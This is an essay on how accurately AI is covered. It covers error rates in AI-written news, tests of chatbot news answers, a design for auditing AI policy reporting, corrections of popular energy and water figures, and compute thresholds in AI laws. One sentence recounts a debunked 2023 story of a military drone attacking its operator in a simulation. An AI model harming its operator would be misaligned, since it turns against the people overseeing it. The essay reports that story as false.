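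Still, the checklist would make a good first draft of a codebook. Researchers have also compared single stories with their sources. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* compares a Washington Post article about Google's chatbot LaMDA with the technical paper on it, and lists phrases that make the program sound like a person. The Post also covered a robot hand that OpenAI had trained to handle a Rubik's cube. It reported that nobody had explicitly programmed the hand to solve the puzzle, and later published a correction explaining that the research was about physically manipulating the cube. These cases show that mistakes happen, but they are too few to show how often.

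### News stories that AI writes

AI also writes some of the news. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) covers 186,507 articles that about 1,500 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 9.1% of them, 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing. It flagged 16% of the science and technology articles.

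Russell and colleagues then checked by hand 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one fabricated or false claim in 41% of the AI-generated articles and 5% of the human-written ones. The 95% confidence intervals are about 32% to 51% and 2% to 11%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

One article claimed that 52% of adult women in the United States are on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The true figure is 19%. Another contained quotations from a county meeting that do not appear in the transcript. A newspaper's article about its own history claimed that the paper printed five days a week, when it prints two.

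AI may not have caused all the extra errors. Small newspapers use AI more than large ones, and they presumably have fewer editors to catch mistakes from any source. The Medicaid figure appears in a quotation, so the speaker may have got it wrong. But *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) studied a newsroom that used AI to turn articles into short videos, and traced each mistake to its origin. The AI tool had introduced 11 of the 15 major errors, and the people making the videos accepted and filmed them.

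The 5% for human-written articles looks too low beside the 48% of American stories in which Maier's sources marked a factual error. Russell and colleagues likely checked only what an outsider can check, so they would not notice a misremembered conversation or a wrong job title that appears nowhere else. Their 5% is probably a better guide to fabrication than to accuracy in general.

Even on these figures, people produce more false claims than AI does, because they write most of the news. Leaving mixed articles aside, about 2 in every 100 published articles are AI-written and flawed (5.2% of articles at a 41% error rate), while between 4 and 5 are human-written and flawed (91% at a 5% error rate).

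### Why tests of AI assistants disagree

Other readers ask a chatbot about the news or let a web browser summarise it. DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025) cites a survey in which 7% of online news consumers and 15% of those under 25 got news from AI chatbots.

The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) extended an earlier BBC project. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity common news questions, and journalists reviewed about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major factual errors in 20%. One answer named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office.

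Two large studies are more favourable. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, used a language model to help write 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories in six languages. Four of the six chatbots they tested answered more than 90% correctly, and the best answered 95.6% correctly. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, checked 41,331 summaries that three browsers had produced from American news articles. On average, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences in a summary, contradicted 2.5%, and neither confirmed nor ruled out the other 14.7%.

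These results are closer than they look, because the journalists judged whole answers while Xia and colleagues counted sentences. Summaries in a subset that Xia and colleagues read closely had about ten sentences each. If each sentence independently had a 2.5% chance of contradicting the article, about 22% of summaries would contain at least one contradiction, which is close to the 20% of answers in which the journalists found major factual errors. Errors probably cluster in certain summaries, so the real share of flawed summaries should be lower, but "broadly accurate" and "a fifth contain a serious error" can describe similar performance.

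The broadcasters also set a higher standard, failing answers with correct facts if the sourcing was bad. This is the main reason for the gap between 45% and 20%. The broadcasters' interests may also have contributed, since the EBU is campaigning for stricter enforcement against AI companies and its members lose readers when chatbots answer questions about their reporting. Still, the journalists had no reason to favour one assistant over another, and the tests that used language models as judges also have weaknesses.

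The tasks also differed. A browser that summarises an open page already has the right source, and finding it is the hardest part of answering a news question. Suzgun and colleagues traced over 70% of chatbots' errors to finding the wrong source or no relevant one. Multiple-choice options also help chatbots. When the researchers removed the options in a one-day comparison, accuracy fell by 11 to 13 percentage points for the best systems and by 16 to 17 on average.

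Models do even worse when a question contains a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues changed a detail in some questions to introduce a false premise, as someone who half remembers a story might. Accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%, and one model accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

Chatbots do better against falsehoods that are already famous. The broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda (Abu-Fadel 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods (Huo 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*), but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

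Chatbots can assess widely debunked claims more easily because they can find the debunking, but this doesn't always help. Several chatbots gave Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, misinformation about false claims and fake images even after it had published its own checks (Full Fact, 2026).

The assistants are improving. When the BBC repeated its own test in 2025, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, according to the EBU. Companies have since released newer models than those tested. Improvement may be slower for subjective errors. Jordaan's *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (2026) describes chatbots that get the facts right but fail on context and judgement. *AI research summaries ‘exaggerate findings’, study warns* (Times Higher Education, 2025) covers a study in which AI summaries of scientific papers overgeneralised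 far more often than the papers did, especially when the researchers told the software not to exaggerate.

None of these tests was about AI policy. But accuracy varied by only five percentage points across the 19 topics that Xia and colleagues compared, so browser summaries of AI policy stories are probably about as reliable as summaries of other stories.

### Designing an audit of AI policy writing

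An auditor could use existing methods to measure the accuracy of news coverage of AI policy, for example by estimating the share of articles published in one year that contain at least one factual error.

The auditor first needs a sampling frame, the list from which to draw articles at random. It might cover 40 newspapers, magazines and policy newsletters, and include opinion pieces because much of the debate takes place in them. A search for "AI" also returns irrelevant articles. Piper and Pearman's search returned 48,201 articles, some of them about Air India, and only 8,924 remained after they removed those not mainly about AI. The auditor would then keep only the articles that discuss a law, a regulator or some other safeguard, and decide whether to count a wire story printed in ten newspapers once or ten times.

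Missing articles can bias the sample. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 26% of the articles they selected, mostly because of paywalls, registration pages and dead links. If newspapers with paywalls check their facts more carefully, a sample without them will make coverage look less accurate than it is. The auditor should use a licensed archive and save each article on the day it appears.

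The next step is to extract the claims. Xia and colleagues had a language model break each summary into sentences that make sense on their own, and the same can be done with articles. For example, a hypothetical article might say, "The state's new law, passed in March, makes companies test every chatbot before release, which critics say will drive start-ups away." This sentence contains three checkable claims: the law passed in March, it requires companies to test every chatbot before release, and critics say it will drive start-ups away. The auditor sets aside whether start-ups will leave, because that is a forecast.

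Coders need a written evidence standard before they start checking. The evidence is the text for a law, the paper for a research finding, and a recording or transcript for a quotation. Coders mark a claim as false only if the record, as it stood on the day of publication, contradicts it, so that a reporter isn't blamed for a later amendment. Rounded figures don't count as errors. Claims with no available record go into a separate "unverifiable" category. For each error, coders also note whether it overstates a danger, understates one or does neither.

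With 400 articles, the margin of error is at most about 5 percentage points. The usual formula for a 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of articles with an error and *n* is the number of articles. The margin is widest when *p* is 0.5, which gives 1.96 × √(0.25/400), or 4.9 points. Halving the margin would take 1,600 articles. Splitting the 400 into four groups of 100, say by type of outlet, would widen it to nearly 10 points for each group.

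The sample would also give only a rough idea of whether false alarms or false reassurances are more common. If 80 articles contained one error each, a split of 50 false alarms to 30 false reassurances would probably reflect a real difference, but a split of 45 to 35 could easily be due to chance.

Two coders should check every article independently, without knowing the outlet, and ideally they should disagree about AI policy. Their rate of agreement can mislead, because two people who flag articles at random will often agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It equals (*P*<sub>o</sub> − *P*<sub>e</sub>)/(1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>), where *P*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement rate and *P*<sub>e</sub> is the rate expected by chance. If each coder flags half the articles, by chance they will both flag an article 25% of the time and both pass it 25% of the time, so *P*<sub>e</sub> is 0.5. With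 85% agreement, kappa is (0.85 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.70.

The same 85% means much less when errors are rare:

| 400 articles | Each coder flags 200 | Each coder flags 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag the article | 170 | 10 |
| Only the first coder flags it | 30 | 30 |
| Only the second coder flags it | 30 | 30 |
| Neither flags it | 170 | 330 |
| Agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
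| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.17 |

In the right-hand column, the coders agree on only 10 of the 70 articles that at least one of them flagged. An auditor who reported 85% agreement without kappa would be making a subjective error. Russell and colleagues reported both figures when they compared Pangram with another detector on a balanced set of 1,000 articles. The two detectors agreed on 88.2% of the articles, for a kappa of 0.764.

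Coders can agree and still be wrong, and the 5-point margin covers only sampling error. Suppose 20% of articles contain an error, and the coders catch 80% of those but also wrongly flag 10% of the accurate ones. They will report that 24% of articles contain an error, and a larger sample would not correct this. To estimate how often coders make such mistakes, the auditor could ask specialists to recheck some of the articles, including ones that both coders passed.

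### What the audit could not detect

The audit would miss most subjective errors, such as a missing comparison. Coders could rate emphasis and omissions separately, but they would probably agree with each other less, and their views on AI would influence the ratings more.

The audit would also miss errors that can't be checked against public records. Companies keep many details of their models and data centres secret, so auditors may have to class a wrong figure as unverifiable, along with correct ones. If 20% of articles contained a proven error, and another 15% contained no proven error but made doubtful claims that couldn't be checked, the real rate could be anywhere from 20% to 35%. Like the audits of health news, this one would pass an article that accurately repeats a mistaken paper.

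The audit would not cover podcasts, speeches or private briefings for legislators, some of which may affect policy more than any newspaper. It also would not measure how many people read or believed an error. A sample of 400 articles would have about a 13% chance of missing a false figure that appears in one article in 200. Coders would find the figure twice on average, and they would give it no more weight than a wrong date, even if it was the one number every legislator remembered.

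## Are the common claims about AI's energy and water use correct?

Critics of AI's environmental costs often say that training one AI model emits as much carbon as five cars do in their lifetimes, and that a Google data centre in Chile would use a thousand times as much water as the town around it. Both claims were wrong from the start, by factors of about 90 and 1,000 respectively. Critics also often say that a chatbot uses a bottle of water to write an email. That figure was probably far too high when the Washington Post published it in 2024, and the researcher who supplied it now says that it doesn't describe current systems. Another common claim, that a chatbot query takes ten times as much energy as a web search, may have been fair in 2023 but is now out of date.

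All four errors overstate AI's footprint. Technology companies and some people who debunk these claims understate it, usually by leaving part of it out.

### Five cars

*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated the carbon emissions from training several language-processing programs. Its highest estimate was 626,155 pounds (284 metric tons) of carbon dioxide. The comparison to five cars comes from the paper's figure of 126,000 pounds for the lifetime emissions of an average car, including fuel. Karen Hao, who later wrote *Empire of AI*, reported the result in MIT Technology Review under a headline that attributed the emissions to training "a single AI model".

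The 284 tons were for a neural architecture search, in which software tries thousands of designs for a model and keeps the best. Google researchers had run one to improve a translation model. Strubell and colleagues also estimated that training a standard translation model once emits 192 pounds, about a tenth of one passenger's share of a flight between New York and San Francisco. So even if the estimate for the search had been right, the headline was more than 3,000 times too high.

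The estimate for the search was also wrong. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, used Google's internal measurements to calculate that the search had emitted 3.2 tons, about a twentieth of one car's lifetime emissions. They traced the error to three assumptions.

| Assumption in the 2019 estimate | What Google did | Effect on the estimate |
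|---|---|---|
| Every candidate design ran at full size | Tested the candidates on a much smaller version of the task | 18.7 times too high |
| The search ran on ordinary graphics chips | Used its own chips, which do more work per watt | 3.3 times too high |
| The data centre was average, with 58% extra electricity for cooling and other overhead | Used a data centre with 10% overhead | 1.4 times too high |

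Together these made the estimate about 88 times too high. Strubell and colleagues were nearly right about the carbon intensity of the electricity. They assumed 0.433 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, and the figure for Google's data centre in Georgia was 0.431. But Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, listed carbon intensity among the wrong assumptions when they summarised the correction a year later.

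Most of the people who corrected the estimate worked for Google, which had a reason to prefer a smaller number, but outsiders can check much of the arithmetic. Strubell and colleagues calculated in 2019 that the search would take 32,623 hours on one of Google's chips, and Patterson and colleagues give 32,633. Strubell's team didn't have the chip's power draw, which Google had not published, so they estimated how long the search would take on graphics chips, using the speed of a bigger model. Most of the error came from that step. Their table lists the search as costing $44,000 to $147,000 on Google's chips and $943,000 to $3.2 million on graphics chips, a twentyfold difference that might have made a reviewer suspicious.

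According to Patterson and colleagues, more than 1,000 papers had cited the 2019 study by 2022, and some had mistaken the one-off footprint of the search for the footprint of training every model. Masley, the reader who caught Hao's mistake about Chile and whose blog mostly defends data centres against environmental criticism, counts 2,730 citations for the original and 1,613 for the correction. That gap is smaller than one might expect, though citations are a crude measure because researchers also cite both papers for other reasons. The gap was much wider in the press, where Masley found hardly any coverage of the correction. The environmental group Earth.Org was still publishing the old figure in late 2025. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the risks of language models with over 13,600 citations, also relies on that figure.

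Lobbyists used the figure too. In *Rethinking Concerns About AI's Energy Use*, a report for a technology policy think tank, Castro (2024) complains that groups critical of AI kept citing the 2019 study after the correction. One example is a letter the American Civil Liberties Union sent to the White House in October 2021, six months after Google's engineers published their figures. The letter objected to the environmental impact of a planned national computing facility for AI researchers.

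Some people defend the five-cars claim as right in direction, and they have a point. Training GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT, emitted about 552 tons in 2020, nearly twice the mistaken estimate for the search. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) shows that the impact of training has continued to grow even though chips and data centres have become more efficient. Patterson and colleagues at Google, who had corrected the estimate for the search, predicted in 2022 that the total carbon footprint of training would level off and then shrink if the whole field adopted efficient practices, but so far it has not levelled off.

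A false number is not evidence for a trend, even when the trend turns out to be real. The claim was also misleading about architecture search itself, which led to lower emissions in this case. The search used 7.5 megawatt-hours and produced a more efficient design, and using that design to train Google's chatbot Meena saved about 15 times the emissions of the search. A funder who refused to pay for such searches because of the headline would probably have increased emissions.

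Masley instead argues that the emissions from training a model should be divided among its users, as one would divide the cost of making a CD. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to use a chatbot, but it matters less to someone setting a national emissions target, which has to cover total emissions.

### A town's water in Chile

The thousandfold error in *Empire of AI* came from a wrong unit in an official document. Google had told the Chilean government that its proposed data centre in Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people, could use 169 litres of drinking water a second, or 5.33 billion litres a year. Hao compared this with a government figure for the town's residential use, which was labelled in litres but was really in cubic metres (1,000 litres each). Residents actually used 5.10 billion litres in 2019, so the data centre could use about 4.5% more than they did.

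A short calculation would have exposed the error, though comparing the book with the document it cited would not have. At 169 litres a second, the data centre would draw 14.6 million litres a day, or about 166 litres for each of the 88,000 residents. That is ordinary household use. *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (Masley, 2025) puts the average Chilean's use of municipal water at 180 litres a day. For the original claim to be true, each resident would have had to drink, cook and wash with about 0.16 litres a day, less than a glassful. Hao accepts that checking whether the document's numbers made sense would have prevented the mistake.

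Hao and Masley still disagree about the 169 litres, which is the most that Google would have been allowed to draw. Masley thinks using this maximum misleads readers, because companies apply for enough water to cover a full building on the hottest day with the least efficient cooling. Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, had permission to draw about the same amount and used roughly 20% of it. Hao keeps the maximum because researchers don't agree on how much to discount it and because companies can ask for more water later. Amazon, for example, sought a 48% increase for three existing data centres in the Spanish region of Aragon. Hao's corrected sentence says only that the data centre "could use" more water than the residents.

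Hao compares the data centre's water use with that of Cerrillos residents, while Masley compares it with use across the water system that serves about 650,000 people in Cerrillos and neighbouring areas. Masley estimates that the data centre would have added 3% to the system's annual demand, although the assumed million gallons a day works out to about 2.6%. At the permitted maximum, it would have added nearly 10%.

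A town deciding whether to grant the permit should look at the maximum, because that is what it would be agreeing to, and Chile was nine years into a severe drought when Google applied. An estimate of AI's total water use should use the likely figure. Adding up permits would overstate the total several times over if other sites resemble The Dalles, though one site in Oregon is weak evidence that they do.

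### A bottle of water per email

This claim began as a more modest estimate by Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside. He said in an interview for The Markup's *The Secret Water Footprint of AI Technology* (2023) that ChatGPT needs a half-litre bottle of water for a conversation of 20 to 50 questions and answers. His research group later revised the range to 10 to 50 medium-length responses from GPT-3 in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023).

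Their calculation multiplies the electricity a response uses by the water that evaporates per unit of electricity, both at the data centre and at the power stations that supply it:

water = server energy × (cooling water per kWh + overhead × power-station water per kWh)

"Making AI Less 'Thirsty'" estimates that an average American data centre uses about 17 millilitres of water per response, so a 500-millilitre bottle covers about 30 responses. The estimate assumes 0.004 kWh per response, 0.55 litres of water per kWh for cooling, an energy overhead factor of 1.17, and 3.14 litres per kWh for power generation. Only 2.2 of the 17 millilitres evaporate at the data centre. The total varies with climate and electricity supply, from 7 millilitres in Ireland to 48 in Washington State.

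The Washington State figure is so high because the state gets most of its electricity from dams, and Li and colleagues count evaporation from the reservoirs. Masley, in *I might have found the specific way*, objects that the reservoirs would lose this water whether or not a data centre bought the electricity. Masley calculates that leaving out this evaporation would reduce the 48 millilitres to about 5.5. Counting it is a legitimate choice, and the researchers disclose it, but people who assume the data centre itself uses all this water will be misled.

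In September 2024, Verma and Tan reported a new estimate from the same university in *A Bottle of Water Per Email*, a Washington Post article. It was that ChatGPT, running on the newer GPT-4 model, would use 519 millilitres of water to write one 100-word email. They cautioned that the exact burden was "nearly impossible to quantify". Fortune (2024) repeated the number within days. According to Masley, the fact-checking site Snopes also repeated it in January 2025, as did Newsweek in February 2026.

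The new figure was about 30 times the old one because it was based on 140 watt-hours of electricity per email, up from 4 watt-hours per GPT-3 response. Masley argues that this was implausible even in 2024. A server running GPT-4 drew about 10 kilowatts, so using 140 watt-hours on one email would occupy the whole server for 50 seconds, but servers handle many requests at once and answer each within seconds.

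It is less clear where the 140 figure came from. From remarks Ren made on a podcast, Masley infers that Ren took the energy use of a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and scaled it up to GPT-4's rumoured 1.8 trillion. If the rumours were right, GPT-4 activated only about 280 billion of them at a time. Masley concludes that the estimate was 50 to 250 times too high. But Ren told the magazine Sentient, in *Everyone's Talking About ChatGPT's Water Use*, that the energy figure came from the mid-2024 version of EcoLogits, an online calculator. Masley's case that the figure is too high is stronger than the explanation of where it came from.

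Ren told Sentient that the 2024 estimate was the best available at the time, and that it "should not be used to describe general AI/ChatGPT or today's optimized systems". Ren now estimates that an average chatbot answer uses about 15 millilitres of water, including the water used by power stations. EcoLogits currently gives about 6 millilitres for an email, but the figure of 519 also came from this calculator, so its new figure shouldn't be treated as precise either.

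Both older estimates still appear in research. For example, *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) applies the 10-to-50 range to AI responses in general, though Li and colleagues calculated it for a model from 2020. The paper also gives their withdrawal forecast for 2027 as AI's "water footprint", which confuses withdrawal with consumption, as Hao's book did. Li and colleagues expect AI to consume only about a tenth of that amount.

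### Ten web searches

Castro traces the claim that an AI query uses ten times as much energy as a web search to an October 2023 article in the journal Joule. In it, Alex de Vries estimated from published chip and model specifications that one query to GPT-3.5 takes about 3 watt-hours. The tenfold comparison implies 0.3 watt-hours per search, a figure Google published in 2009.

Newer estimates of the energy used by a chatbot query are about a tenth of de Vries's. The research group Epoch AI put a typical ChatGPT query at 0.3 watt-hours in early 2025. That June, Sam Altman gave an average of 0.34 without explaining how OpenAI had measured it. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured median of 0.24 watt-hours for a text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant, about as much energy as nine seconds of television.

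A chatbot query in 2025 uses about as much energy as a search did in 2009, roughly 0.3 watt-hours. Searches may now use more energy than they did then, because search engines often put an AI-written summary above the results, while chatbot queries may have come to use less.

The ratio also changes too fast to be a useful rule of thumb. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell by a factor of 33 in a year. If so, it was about 8 watt-hours in May 2024, or 26 times the old search figure. The "ten times" claim would then have understated Gemini's energy use that spring and overstated it a year later.

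Estimates differ partly because researchers count different things. Most tests cover only the chips that do the calculations, and by that measure the median Gemini prompt would use 0.10 watt-hours. Elsworth and colleagues also counted the rest of the server, the machines that sit idle in case demand rises, and the building's cooling, and got 0.24 watt-hours. For one open model, two common test methods gave results that differed by a factor of six.

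| Estimate | Energy per answer | Water per answer | What the water figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, GPT-3 | 4 Wh | 17 ml | Cooling and power stations |
| Verma and Tan, GPT-4 email, 2024 | 140 Wh | 519 ml | Cooling and power stations |
| Altman, average ChatGPT query, 2025 | 0.34 Wh | 0.3 ml | Not stated |
| Elsworth and colleagues, median Gemini text prompt, 2025 | 0.24 Wh | 0.26 ml | Cooling only |
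| Mistral, a French AI company, 400-token answer (roughly 300 words), 2025 | Not given | 45 ml | Life-cycle assessment |

The best-supported estimate of the energy a current model uses for a short text answer is 0.2 to 0.4 watt-hours. The EcoLogits calculator gave 2 to 7 watt-hours for a short answer in 2025, but it estimates energy use without companies' internal data on how efficiently they run their servers.

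### What the reassuring figures leave out

Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres per prompt is a careful measurement, but *Expert Assessment* (2025) points out that it excludes the water power stations use to generate the electricity. At Li and colleagues' rate of 3.14 litres per kilowatt-hour, the 0.24 watt-hours used per prompt adds about 0.75 millilitres. That brings the total to about 1 millilitre, nearly four times the published number. A bottle of water would still cover about 500 answers, so including this water doesn't make the claim about emails correct. But someone who multiplied 0.26 by billions of prompts to estimate Google's effect on water supplies would underestimate it.

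Google's figure also leaves out training, which could matter more. According to Castro, inference used about 60% of Google's machine learning energy between 2019 and 2021. If that share still holds, including the other 40% would add two-thirds to the energy per query. Masley divided the estimated 50 gigawatt-hours used to train GPT-4 by 50 billion prompts (corrected from an initial guess of 200 billion) and got 1 watt-hour per prompt. Masley calls this a 33% increase, having assumed that each prompt already used 3 watt-hours. Added to Google's 0.24 watt-hours, it would make the total about five times as high. Although GPT-4's training and Gemini's prompts involve different models, the example shows that training becomes a larger share of the footprint as the energy used per prompt falls.

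A median is also the wrong number for calculating a total. It describes the middle prompt, and people who have an AI agent write software for hours can use many times as much energy without changing the median. Elsworth and colleagues restricted their figure to text prompts and described it correctly, but using it as the average for all AI use understates AI's footprint.

National totals can also hide local strain. In the United States, the West and Southwest have about 20% of the servers but account for about 70% of the industry's "water scarcity footprint", a measure that gives more weight to water used where it is scarcer, according to *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree*. In the Microsoft figures that Li and colleagues use, a data centre in Arizona evaporates nearly 12 times as much cooling water per unit of electricity as one in Virginia. Annual averages can hide strain too, because some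 cooling systems need water mainly on the hottest days, when other local demand is also high. So the statement that data centres use a small share of a country's water can be true and still be a subjective error in a story about Phoenix.

Companies also answer complaints about water by saying that their data centres have "closed-loop" cooling, in which the same liquid circulates past the servers and carries the heat away without evaporating. But the heat still has to leave the building. If it leaves through a cooling tower, water evaporates there. Dry coolers, which work like a car radiator, evaporate no water on site, but the fans and chillers generally need more electricity, and power stations evaporate water to produce it.

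Li and colleagues warn that dry cooling could increase total water use, because it needs more electricity and generating electricity evaporates water. They don't test this, but their figures allow a rough check. In Arizona, Microsoft's data centres evaporate 1.63 litres per kilowatt-hour for cooling, and local power generation evaporates about 4.96. Dry cooling would therefore save water overall unless it added more than about 33 kilowatt-hours for every 100 that the servers use. In Virginia, where cooling evaporates only 0.14 litres and generation about 2.39, an extra 6 kilowatt-hours per 100 would cancel the saving. So closed-loop claims are probably true of total water use in the places where local water matters most. They leave out the extra electricity, which the company's neighbours may notice in other ways.

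Reassurances can also go out of date. Castro argued in January 2024 that AI's energy use was unlikely to surge, partly because machine learning had stayed at 10% to 15% of Google's energy use for three years. Castro also expected AI improvements to slow, since models already did well on many tests. AI has kept improving quickly since then, and forecasts of its electricity use have gone up.

### What data centres use now

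The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in December 2024 that US data centres used about 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's total. Servers built for AI accounted for about 40 terawatt-hours of that, a little under a quarter. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres worldwide used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, roughly 1.5% of all electricity.

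Forecasts of AI's electricity use vary widely. In 2023, de Vries forecast that AI would use 85 to 134 terawatt-hours worldwide in 2027. In 2024, Berkeley Lab projected that AI servers would use 150 to 300 terawatt-hours in the United States alone in 2028. They differ mostly over how many chips companies will buy and how hard they will run them. A writer who quotes either forecast should say whose it is.

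Berkeley Lab expects American data centres to evaporate 150 billion to 280 billion litres of water a year for cooling by 2028, two to four times the 2023 level, which implies about 70 billion litres in 2023. At the rate residents of Cerrillos use water at home, that would supply about 1.2 million people for a year. This is a small amount for a country of more than 330 million, but it could strain a few dry counties if much of it came from them. The total is far larger and far less certain when it includes water used by power stations. Li and colleagues expect AI worldwide to consume up to 600 billion litres in 2027, but calculate from Berkeley Lab's numbers that AI in the United States alone could consume about 2,000 billion litres in 2028.

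Data centres can raise or lower household electricity bills, depending on where they are and who pays for new equipment. A big new customer can lower everyone's rates by sharing the fixed cost of power lines and plants with spare capacity. It can raise them when the grid needs new plants and lines and the regulator spreads the cost over all customers. Researchers at Berkeley Lab and the consulting firm Brattle found in 2025 that electricity prices had tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster after 2019. Over roughly the same period, however, demand from data centres raised electricity prices in the region run by PJM, the grid operator for 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois and for Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions in which power plants bid for payments to be available when demand peaks. Its independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of the 2025–26 auction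 to existing and expected data centres. That is about $140 for each of the region's 67 million residents, though businesses pay part of it.

Campaigners who say that data centres raise everybody's bills are therefore wrong about much of the country, but companies can't accurately say that data centres lower bills in PJM. The Berkeley Lab and Brattle finding covers years when many states had spare capacity, so it may not hold as data centres grow.

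Many of these ranges are wide because companies withhold the data that would narrow them. Fewer than a third of data centre operators measure how efficiently they use water, according to *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree*, so most could not report it even if the law required them to. OpenAI has not said where it trained GPT-3, which is why Li and colleagues could only estimate its water use from averages across Microsoft's sites. Hardly anyone outside the chip industry knows how much water it takes to make an AI server, so Li and colleagues left that out of their estimates. Google's paper was the first to measure energy, emissions and water for a large AI product in actual use.

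## Are computing power, the history of AI models and AI laws described correctly?

Public discussion often gets these subjects wrong, and people on every side of the debate make mistakes. In January 2025, commentators compared the $5.6 million price of one training run by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, with the billions that American companies spend on all their AI work. In 2023, news outlets reported that a military drone had attacked its operator in a simulation, but the simulation never took place. In 2024, opponents of a California safety bill claimed that it could send developers to jail for failing to foresee misuse, and the bill's author replied by misstating when the state could sue developers. Anyone who read the original paper or bill could have caught most of these errors. The drone error was harder to catch because the officer who told the story had got it wrong.

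### What a compute threshold measures

A model's total training compute is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Legislators base thresholds on it because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, and each does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. That is about 40% of the theoretical peak of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Together the chips do 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second, so 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and 10<sup>25</sup> would take under three days.

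The table also gives a price, assuming, as DeepSeek did, that a chip rents for $2 an hour. The first row estimates DeepSeek's total from its reported chip-hours, assuming the same speed per chip.

| Training compute | Where the figure comes from | Time on 100,000 chips | Rental price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | DeepSeek's V3 training run | 1.2 days | $5.6 million |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | EU AI Act | 2.9 days | $14 million |
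| 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Fine-tuning threshold in California's SB 1047, which never became law | 8.7 days | $42 million |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | California and New York laws | 29 days | $139 million |

Newer chips are faster, so the times and prices for a given threshold fall every year.

As of December 2026, the European Union and three American states have laws with a compute threshold. California's SB 53, in effect since January, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that this total includes both the original training run and later modifications. New York's RAISE Act uses the same number but covers only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. Those companies must register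 with the state by 1 January 2027. Fines are up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Illinois has passed a law that takes effect in 2027. It is based on the other two and adds outside audits, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), which estimates that only a few companies currently meet the revenue and compute thresholds.

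The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations poses systemic risk, though its developer can contest this. The European Commission's guidelines use a lower figure, 10<sup>23</sup>, as a rough test of whether a model counts as general-purpose. Both numbers are correct, so a writer who quotes one has to explain what it is for.

Congress has passed no law that lets the government block dangerous AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced models, all of which would give the government that power. Existing state laws don't. People mistake compute thresholds for bans often enough that legislative staff have had to correct them. In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 1047* (2024), noted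 "misconception" about the bill and explained that it did not ban AI above a compute threshold or set up a licensing system.

Other disputes about thresholds concern what they will cover in the future. In October 2026 David Sacks warned that a draft federal bill with a 10<sup>25</sup> threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks had been the White House's AI adviser when President Trump moved against state AI laws in 2025. He would probably be right if compute were the only test, since many start-ups can find $14 million, but a revenue test like New York's would exempt them.

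### Totals and speeds

SB 1047 used operations and operations per second in neighbouring definitions. It covered a model if training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million. It also put duties on the owners of a "computing cluster" with a theoretical maximum of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. The 100,000 chips in the example above would just qualify, because each has a theoretical peak of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. A reporter who dropped "per second" would make the threshold for clusters look a million times lower than the one for models.

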